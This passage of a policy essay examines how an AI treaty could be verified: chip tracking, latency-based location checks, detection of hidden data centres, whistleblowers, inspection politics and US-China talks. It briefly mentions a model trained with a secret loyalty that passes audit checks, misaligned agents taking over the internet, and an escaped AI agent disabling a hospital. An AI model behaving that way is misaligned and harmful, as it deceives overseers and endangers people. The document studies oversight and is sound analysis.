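Even if all these tools worked perfectly and showed that the tuberculosis company had followed the rule, the rule itself could be a poor one. Even a low limit on training operations could be a poor rule because, as Ansari notes, a model can also gain abilities by learning from a larger model or by using more compute when it answers. A biological test would be more direct, but it would protect people only from the dangers its designers had thought of.

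A model with a secret loyalty could also pass this check. If the company had trained the loyalty into the model, repeating the training exactly would reproduce it, and the snapshots would match.

The company's records also could not show who will have access to the model next year or what the cure will cost. And dangerous use may need very little computing. A model that uses a trillion of its weights for each token needs roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ operations to write a million tokens, which could include detailed help with a weapon. That is about one twenty-millionth of the five-point error in the compute account, so inspectors who relied on power meters and accounts would not notice it.

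## Whether hidden computing or research could be found

A government or company that wanted to break the rules could do the forbidden work at a site inspectors don't know about. Suppose inspectors confirm everything the tuberculosis company declared about its 100,000 chips, while its government runs another 10,000 in an unreported building. The declared site would pass whether or not the second one existed, so inspectors couldn't learn from the result whether there was a hidden site. Iraq's declared nuclear material was also in order before 1991, even though the country had a secret nuclear weapons program.

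Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for hidden chips is the part of a treaty most likely to fail as the computing needed for a violation falls, because small sites leave few traces. Inspectors would have to combine several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it can reveal | Likely false alarms | Who can use it | State of the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | Who bought how many chips | Resold, scrapped or badly recorded chips | Countries where chipmakers and sellers operate | In use, with large gaps |
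| Signal-delay checks | That a working chip is within some distance of a known server | Slow networks; chips in storage | Chip designers and governments that can compel them | Prototypes |
| Site visits | Whether the chips are there and working | Chips away for repair; old inventories | Exporting countries or treaty inspectors, if the host agrees | In use |
| Satellite images | Large cooling equipment | Factories, ordinary data centres | Anyone who can buy images | In use for large sites |
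| Electricity records | Heavy demand day and night | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills | The host country and anyone it shares them with | Records exist; access is the problem |
| Whistleblowers | Secret sites and orders | Grudges, rumours | Any country that can protect them | Ready |
| Staff interviews | Accounts that conflict | Nervous or forgetful honest people | Inspectors with a right to ask | Ready |
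| National intelligence | Purchases, hiring, plans | Misread or planted information | Mainly states with large agencies | In use |

### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart consider tracking chips more reliable than looking for secret data centres, partly because several small sites may be able to train a model together. New chips are easier to track because TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that AI chips need, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make their high-bandwidth memory. If treaty members couldn't track a factory's output, they could in principle halt it.

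Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and matched 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace all but about a million of the rest. Those million chips probably have many owners, but a single owner with all of them could repeat the tuberculosis company's declared training run in about a week.

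The buildings Epoch had found housed only 15 percent of the chips, although it had looked only for large sites. Nvidia sells through server makers, distributors and many small resellers, so the first buyer is often not the final user. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates checks of export documents as low in effectiveness, because smugglers can forge papers or hide behind obscure companies. Stricter checks on who owns the buyer work better, but they happen before the sale and don't show where the chips go afterwards.

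#### What smuggling cases reveal

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says chips have indisputably been diverted to unauthorised countries, including China, though nobody knows how many. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee he now believes people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*.

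Nvidia says it had blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer, by the summer of 2025. But The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose* reports that, according to shipping records, Megaspeed received more than $800 million of equipment containing Nvidia chips over the next eight months. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States and says it complies with export law. About three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees worked on trade compliance. A treaty that relied on sales records would depend on companies that earn money from every chip they sell, including chips that later go missing.

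A chip can also stay where its seller sent it while someone elsewhere uses it remotely. One investor told AFP that Nvidia chips could sit in Malaysia's Johor region "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". Washington has moved to close this loophole, but checking compliance with the new rules will require cloud companies' customer records, because the chip's location would look correct.

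### Locating a chip by the speed of light

Satellite navigation is a poor way to find a chip because the signals often can't get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes timing the chip's replies to messages. This is less precise but harder to falsify. A "landmark" server at a known place sends a message, the chip answers using a secret key that proves its identity, and the server measures the delay. Since no signal can travel faster than light:

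maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a landmark's signal within 4 milliseconds, round trip, can be at most 600 km away. Suppose a company in Johor has bought the chip, and the landmark is in neighbouring Singapore. A 4-millisecond reply would show that the chip isn't in Shenzhen, which is roughly 2,600 km from Singapore, because the round trip would take more than 17 milliseconds. Light is about a third slower in ordinary optical fibre, so officials could lower the limit to 400 km, but only if they were sure the signal had gone through fibre all the way.

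A slow reply reveals much less about where a chip is. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 6,000 km of the landmark server. That range includes both Johor and Shenzhen, and the chip may be in Johor on a congested network. Chips in transit or in a warehouse can't reply. The method also fails if someone steals a chip's key or takes control of a landmark server.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Engineers have tested a basic version on H100 chips, and Nvidia is developing its own. CSET considers timed replies, backed by physical inspections, the most practical approach, but warns that its significant shortcomings have had too little attention. CSET expects the system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive.

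A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to verify where exported chips are. The semiconductor industry's trade association called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia told him privately, but never in writing, that it could comply, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would make some overseas cloud providers use its tracking tool, which covers more than 100,000 chips (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). That is about half a percent of Epoch's total. These measures would not locate chips designed in China, such as Huawei's, unless Beijing accepted a similar system.

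#### Going to look

When a reply is late or missing, somebody has to visit. US prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro fooled inspectors by setting up non-working replicas with copied serial numbers in place of servers already shipped to China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment works, and suggest that a powered-on chip could use its key to prove its identity.

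They also propose a cheaper test in which US officials pick chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby embassy. If a tenth of an owner's chips had left the country, 30 requests would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one of the missing chips. Honest owners would occasionally miss the deadline, so a failure would lead to an investigation before any penalty. The United States can impose such terms on its exports, but Zambia makes no AI chips and has nothing comparable to withhold.

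### Searching for the building

A site's size determines both how easy it is to find and what it can train. The times below assume 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip:

| H100 equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large plant | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 3 days | 290 days |
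| 1,000 | 1 MW | Units like those on a hospital or supermarket | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 290 days | 79 years |

Analysts can find most sites above 10 megawatts on satellite images if nobody is hiding them. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a computer program recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Four is a small sample, but the physical explanation, that smaller sites use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings, is convincing. Governments can use satellites without the suspected country's permission, whereas aircraft take sharper pictures but need access to its airspace.

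Electricity records have a similar limit. A 10-megawatt site stands out to a power company, but so do cryptocurrency mines, heavy industry and the estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres that are at least that large. A 0.1-megawatt site is one of millions of commercial customers. The records also belong to utilities in the country under suspicion, which may refuse to hand them over.

These estimates assume the owner isn't trying to hide. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. In three days, a site with 10,000 chips could exceed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations.

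### People who might talk

A large secret project has many people who could expose it, because data centres need builders, cooling technicians and hardware suppliers as well as researchers. Suppose, for illustration, that each participant had an independent 0.2 percent chance of reporting the project in a given year. The chance of at least one report would be 86 percent with 1,000 participants and about 10 percent with 50. But fear or loyalty could keep a whole workforce quiet, which is why Baker and colleagues consider the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear.

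Money and protection would encourage whistleblowers to report hidden computing or research. The US securities regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that countries could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

Interviews can expose contradictions between colleagues' accounts, but lie detectors would add many false alarms. Suppose inspectors test 10,000 researchers, ten of whom are cheating, with a machine that is right 90 percent of the time. It would flag nine of the cheats and 999 honest people. Scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening, so 90 percent is a generous assumption.

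Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, follow payments and recruit insiders without the other government's consent. Few countries can do this well, and even the best agencies miss things. CSET's *Wuhan’s AI Development* concludes from the sudden rise of DeepSeek that the United States and its allies lack a reliable system for tracking China's progress in AI. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, expects AI to flood technical intelligence with noise and disinformation, which would make human sources more important. Other treaty members would have to accept much of what an agency found without seeing the evidence, because publishing it could expose the source.

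### Watching the research itself

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would restrict research as well as chips. Scher, who helped write it, asks how governments could check such a ban, and leaves open exactly what they should ban. The paper lists 28 mechanisms, some of them preventive. For AI companies and other organisations that declare themselves, they include:

- AI systems that scan code and experiment records for forbidden methods.
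- Resident auditors, and monitoring software on researchers' work devices.
- Official review of research plans in advance and of results before publication.
- Secure workplaces where researchers can't bring personal devices.
- Programs that read what users ask AI models, and what the models answer, for signs of restricted research.

To find secret projects, Scher would add whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, sting operations and searches under international warrants.

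The loss of privacy could be severe. To catch someone using the tuberculosis company's model for forbidden research, a program would have to read every doctor's questions to it. Scher would reduce the intrusion by having automated systems report only suspected violations, with people stepping in when necessary. Science would also suffer, because computer scientists often share unfinished code openly and would have to stop in restricted fields. Officials would also have to guess where a project might lead, and cautious ones could block harmless work in medicine or mathematics.

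Scher warns that governments could use some of these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Whistleblower channels carry little of that risk, and Scher expects them, together with intelligence work, to be the most effective way to find covert projects. That is a good reason to start with whistleblower channels and to demand much stronger evidence before anyone builds the surveillance tools.

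#### What small laboratories can do

Scher concedes that much of this research needs very little hardware. About half of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 came from work that used less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Eight of these chips draw about as much power as a few electric kettles, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

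Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need more chips to learn which are worth using. Scher therefore proposes that inspectors check large training runs on monitored chips for undeclared methods. This could catch a secret laboratory when it tried to use its discovery at a declared site, but not if it had a large hidden site of its own.

Scher guesses that a credible ban would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative and is unsure how easy such a ban would be to verify. Automation could undo part of the ban's effect. Once AI systems can do most of the research, a secret project will need chips but few human experts, so fewer people could report it. METR found that AI already accounts for most of the speed-up in Anthropic's progress, which suggests that governments may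 not have long to set up a system that depends on human witnesses.

### Why a fixed limit weakens

The estimate behind the draft treaty is that better methods cut the operations needed to train a model to a third each year. At that rate, if a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips and 90 days to train today, training it in the same time would take about 10,000 chips after two years, 1,000 after four and 100 after a little more than six. A project that now needs a site visible from space would then fit in a shipping container. Faster chips would reduce the number needed further, and better ways to train across distant sites would let an owner spread the chips over several buildings.

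If governments lowered the limit from 10 megawatts to 0.1 megawatts to keep up, the number of data centres they had to watch would rise from between 335 and 1,325 to between 10,000 and 30,000. Those figures leave out computers in ordinary offices and factories.

The decline might be slower under a treaty. A research ban would leave fewer people looking for better methods. Scher also cites evidence that the benefits of several of the most important recent methods depend on the scale of training, so a small hidden laboratory might gain less from them than the average suggests. But even a slower decline would eventually make a fixed limit ineffective.

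### Whether weak signals add up

Baker and colleagues think that combining their three technical checks on chips with whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence could eventually make states confident that others are complying. They regard these six kinds of evidence as largely independent. If each independently had a 30 percent chance of exposing a secret programme, together they would have an 88 percent chance. A government might well decide that a project costing billions was not worth that risk.

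The calculation assumes that the different kinds of evidence are independent. A government that controls the utilities, the borders and the security service could withhold electricity records, refuse visits and frighten staff all at once. If six kinds of evidence failed together so often that they were only as useful as two independent ones, the chance of exposure would fall to 51 percent.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is fairly optimistic about detection. Its Plan A is a scenario in which the US and China agree to slow AI development and monitor each other's chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the project's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, mostly through sales records and the visibility of giant data centres. A comment under the AI Futures Project's *additional research for plan a* (2026) quotes an estimate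 that China, if it began a year before the deal, could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the US unambiguous evidence. The project says its team had different intuitions about covert programmes and remains substantially uncertain.

Sceptics can accept those figures and still object that finding 98.5 percent of the chips may not be enough if one secret superintelligence could be decisive, as the draft treaty's supporters fear. Of the 20.2 million chips Epoch counted, 1.4 percent is about 280,000, enough to reach 10²⁶ operations in ten days. Even 0.1 percent could reach that total in less than five months.

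How much a missed site matters depends partly on what everyone else is allowed to do. If legal developers keep working with most of the world's chips, a secret project with 1 percent of them will probably fall behind. Under a ban, the same project would have no legal competitors, so it would not need to move quickly. Detection good enough for an inspectorate might therefore be too weak for a ban. Detection is also more likely to be adequate if governments start early. The AI Futures Project considers covert projects much more worrying if an agreement begins after AI has largely taken over AI research.

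#### Exercises that could narrow the disagreement

Governments could test much of this without a treaty:

- **A search exercise.** One team sets up unreported clusters of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 chips in cooperating countries. Other teams search for them with different tools, and referees count false accusations as well as discoveries. If the tools tend to miss different sites, the optimists' case becomes stronger. If they all miss the same ones, adding more tools will help little.
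- **A location trial.** Specialists try to deceive timed replies and return requests under supervision, while honest data centres take part so that officials can measure how often they raise false alarms.
- **A contest with limited computing.** A skilled team gets 1 percent of a leading developer's chips and access to current AI models, and works under strict security on tasks that are safe to attempt. The organisers measure how quickly it falls behind or catches up.

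The search exercise could show that large secret programmes are risky to attempt, but it couldn't show that inspectors would find every one. Even if the searchers found all 20 hidden sites, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Volunteers in a friendly country would also be easier to find and question than people working for a government that punishes leaks. The contest would be more informative for anyone who thinks a single missed site could be fatal, because it would test how much a small secret project could achieve.

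## Whether rival governments would accept checking, and who would check the checkers

Even if engineers perfected these tools, governments could refuse to let a rival use them. Governments have often refused inspections of their weapons, even when limiting those weapons would have saved both sides a lot of money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that they refuse mainly because access thorough enough to prove a country is keeping its promise may also show a rival how to attack it.

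### A deal between two rivals

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one country could arm in secret, while the other watches and can respond by arming or attacking. A deal works only if inspectors are likely enough to catch cheating to deter it, but don't learn so much that their own government would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how these conditions can conflict. North promises not to train a forbidden AI model, and South sends inspectors. If North cheats and gets away with it, it gains 60 points. If South catches it, North loses the 40 points' worth of chips and trade that the deal brings. Cheating doesn't pay as long as:

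chance of detection × 40 ≥ chance of escape × 60

The inspectors therefore need at least a 60 percent chance of catching North. But they would also see how North trains its models and where its data centres are vulnerable. Suppose that full access would make detection certain, and would be worth 50 points to South if it broke the deal and used what it had learned. Partial access would reduce both the chance of detection and the value to South in proportion. If the deal is worth 40 points to South, it has reason to keep its word only with 80 percent of full access or less.

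| Value to South of exploiting full access | Most access North can safely give | Access needed to deter cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 100% | 60% | Anything from 60% up works |
| 50 points | 80% | 60% | 60% to 80% works |
| 100 points | 40% | 60% | No deal is possible |

In the last case, no level of access works, although both countries would be better off with a deal.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The fear was reasonable. In 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had eavesdropped on Iraq's military through the UN inspection system. But the obstruction helped convince Washington that Iraq was hiding weapons.

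Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to make sure Germany stayed weaker. The great powers were most successful at limiting large warships, which spies could monitor without anyone's permission. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself. We can't tell from three chosen cases how often inspection is the main obstacle, but these arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

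### Whether confidential checks would be enough

If inspectors could learn only whether North was cheating, the conflict would disappear. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the two countries would then always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. A trusted cluster that returns only "pass" or "fail" is meant to come close to this. Britain and Norway began work on a nuclear equivalent in 2007. Their prototype, which no treaty has used, measures an object's radiation and shows inspectors only a green or red light.

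Confidential tests would help most at declared data centres. Finding hidden ones requires site visits, interviews and electricity records, which reveal far more than a pass-or-fail result. The theory also suggests that AI is an unusually hard case, because inspectors need closer access when forbidden work looks like ordinary business, and that access is riskier when other secrets are in the same place. A data centre might train a medical model in one hall and run hacking tools for an intelligence agency in the next.

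A more basic problem is that the model treats arms as an expense both sides would be glad to avoid, whereas AI research also produces medicines and profits. A country that limits its research gives up something valuable even if its rival complies fully. Even if perfectly confidential inspection made an agreement possible, it might not make either government want one.

### What AI companies' staff and leaders asked for

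In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on technical tools and institutions that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior people at Google DeepMind. The statement argues that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

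The signatories disagree about how to use such tools, and some are wary of them. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form they should take and hopes they won't become sprawling or excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman of the start-up Thinking Machines wants companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI takes the strongest position, writing that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". The statement is good evidence that people who build these systems want the option of slowing down, but it isn't evidence that any government would accept inspections.

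Global coordination is the last of three steps in Amodei's September plan, after embedded evaluators and coordination among companies in democracies. He wants democratic governments to work with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". The Indian Express reports that he would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. Later, countries might agree on a "speed limit" for AI that builds its own successors. He considers a full global pause unlikely because compliance would be so hard to verify.

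Besides tighter chip controls, he wants to stop Chinese companies from copying American models by training on their answers. He argues that widening the American lead over the next three to five years could leave more room to negotiate limits. But in the same essay he worries that a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. If that fear is justified, the controls might not produce an agreement until years after it was needed.

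Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported Amodei's call, but that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also quotes China's Global Times, which called the plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". That description omits the limits Amodei wants for American companies, but he does openly intend the chip controls to keep China behind, so Chinese officials have reason to suspect that inspectors would serve the same purpose.

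### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have put very little in writing. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said this before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to hold talks on AI. Officials held the first round in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

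Both governments published texts after Xi's state visit to Washington later that month. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh. It commits the countries to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange in November, and to a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House wording, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces, is almost the same but calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither passage mentions inspection or limits on development.

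Trump's comments suggest he didn't want either. Before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterwards he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He thought the country was at least a year ahead, and said that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He objects partly because inspectors might see too much, and partly because he expects to win and so sees little reason for a limit.

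#### The remarks of November

The two presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. There Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI but that people had to be careful with it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted the countries to coordinate on AI's safety risks and keep it under human control.

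The next day Trump told reporters that AI "may be too super", and that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody explained what the guardrails would be, when the countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. Until someone explains them, the agreement has no terms that either government could break or an inspector could check.

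Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview he said the rule covered any "major military operation", which is much narrower. A drone that chose its own target might break the broad version but not the narrow one. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, so outsiders can't tell which version, if either, China accepted.

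Competition continued during these talks. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Bessent said the military agreement wouldn't affect the contest for AI supremacy.

#### What the incident channel still needs

The incident channel is the most practical of these commitments because both countries can benefit from it without trusting each other much. If an AI agent that escaped from an American laboratory shut down a hospital in Shenzhen, Beijing would want to know quickly that it was an accident. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that both sides want to manage a cross-border crisis effectively, and the Chinese side had questioned whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough.

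In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government first needs rules that make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents require a warning, assign technical staff and protect sensitive information. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November, public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

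Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings with a narrow agenda. They draw on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. But China cancelled those meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. If either side could suspend an AI channel in protest, it might be closed during a crisis, when it would be needed most.

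### How a verifier could do harm

Suppose the two governments did agree to inspections. The inspectors would then have power of their own, and Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose secrets, slow innovation and centralise information and power. Each danger has at least one proposed protection, but nobody has tested any of them in an AI agreement between rivals:

| Danger | Proposed protection | Experience so far |
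|---|---|---|
| Inspectors leak or steal trade secrets | Tests that reveal only a result | Small pilots with cooperative companies |
| Officials spy on ordinary users and researchers | Checks limited to very large computing projects | None under an international AI agreement |
| A powerful country or company controls the verifier | Mixed inspection teams | Decades of use in arms control |
| Someone uses the devices to switch off a rival's chips | Approval by several parties; open designs | Routine use in internet security, but not against states that control the hardware |

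#### Trade secrets and surveillance

Nuclear inspectors have already had to work around trade secrets. In 2004 Brazil refused to show the IAEA the centrifuges in its new enrichment plant at Resende, saying it had to protect its technology. After months of argument, the agency accepted an arrangement that kept the machines largely hidden. This works for uranium because inspectors can measure what enters and leaves a plant. AI inspectors would depend on the confidential tests working, because they could learn little about what a model can do from the size of its file.

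To limit surveillance, Baker and colleagues would check only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. This would exempt university laboratories, hospitals and nearly all individual users. They also want whistleblower programmes to have a narrow scope, and warn that governments could abuse better lie detectors. The checks may not stay this limited, though, because officials would have to watch smaller projects as training methods improved.

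#### Who controls the inspectors

Since the early 1990s, Argentina and Brazil, once nuclear rivals, have kept either country from dominating their joint inspectorate by having Argentine inspectors check Brazilian nuclear sites and Brazilian inspectors check Argentine ones. The Open Skies Treaty, which took effect in 2002, let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The host country could examine the cameras and put its own people on board, and any member could get copies of the pictures. These protections worked for years, but when relations worsened, they did not stop the United States from leaving in 2020 or Russia from leaving in 2021.

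Mixed teams protect less well against influence from companies than from countries. Few people outside frontier developers know enough to inspect one, so many inspectors would be former employees, and some would hope to return. An AI inspectorate could ban its staff from owning shares in developers and make them wait before joining one, but it would have to pay them well enough to accept those terms.

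#### Devices with an off switch

A device that can measure a chip's work might also be able to stop it. China already treats this as a danger. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible back doors in the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or kill switches.

Requiring several parties to approve a shutdown, as Baker and colleagues recommend, would make abuse harder. Suppose, for illustration, that five countries hold keys to a shutdown system. Each has a 10 percent chance of misusing its key or losing control of it to a hacker, and a 70 percent chance of approving a justified shutdown:

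| Rule | Chance of a wrongful shutdown | Chance of a justified shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| One country decides | 10% | 70% |
| Any three of the five | 0.9% | 84% |
| All five | 0.001% | 17% |

The three-of-five rule does better on both counts than letting one country decide, while requiring all five to agree would block most justified shutdowns. But the calculation assumes that the five act independently. If three of them were close allies who always voted together, the result would in effect be the same as a single country deciding alone.

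The organisation that coordinates the internet's address system has used a method like this since 2010. Its staff can use the system's master key only when at least three of seven designated people attend. Those people have no military force and don't own the building where the key is kept, so this example doesn't show that the method would survive a government determined to defeat it.

Open designs would let every country's experts look for a hidden switch. Those experts would also need to check that the finished device matched the published design, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. The safest device would have no off switch, which would slow enforcement but give owners one less reason to refuse the device.

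### What governments could do before a treaty

Much of the preparation needs no agreement between the United States and China. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose steps for the United States that would be worth taking even if automated AI research proved less dangerous than many people fear. They work with the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and aren't sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm. They recommend developing verification tools faster and using diplomacy to keep international cooperation possible. They also want a larger American lead over China, partly for bargaining power. Seeking a larger lead has the same drawback as Amodei's plan.

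Governments could start by paying some people to build the tools and others to break them. Baker and colleagues suggest funding from national AI institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Companies and intelligence agencies could then attack the devices, or NIST could run a public contest. A rival government would have little reason to trust a device that only friendly engineers had tried to defeat.

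Joint pilots could come next, and nuclear testing offers a good precedent. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, but it didn't take effect for 16 years, largely because they disagreed about verification. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. The experiment helped them agree on verification methods, which allowed the treaty to come into force in 1990. American and Chinese engineers could similarly test their checks in a third country's data centre, on the training of a small model whose weights and code were already public. Both sides would learn how often the checks failed without risking any secrets.

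Incident reports are the easiest place to begin. According to Fist and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and state whether they involved internal use of a model. Without such a duty, the US government might learn from the Chinese government that an AI agent had escaped. The two governments could agree on a short form that covers when the incident began, which systems it affected and whether it was continuing. They could practise with invented incidents, and nobody would have to disclose a model's weights or training methods.

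Some people fear that governments would misuse tools built for emergencies. Fist and colleagues share this concern. One of their five tests for any policy is that it should not create a regulatory apparatus "likely to be misused", for example by concentrating power in a few companies. But a policy that passes this test under one government can fail it under the next. Officials may also stretch a law written for another purpose, as the June directive against Fable 5 showed.

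Doing nothing carries a similar risk, because frightened officials with no precise tools will use blunt ones. Fist and colleagues mention broad bans on new data centres as one possible result of a backlash against AI. This is a persuasive reason to prepare, but it is a stronger reason to develop some tools than others. A power meter that can't read a customer's data or switch off a chip is much harder to abuse than a device that can do both, whatever the legal limits on their use.
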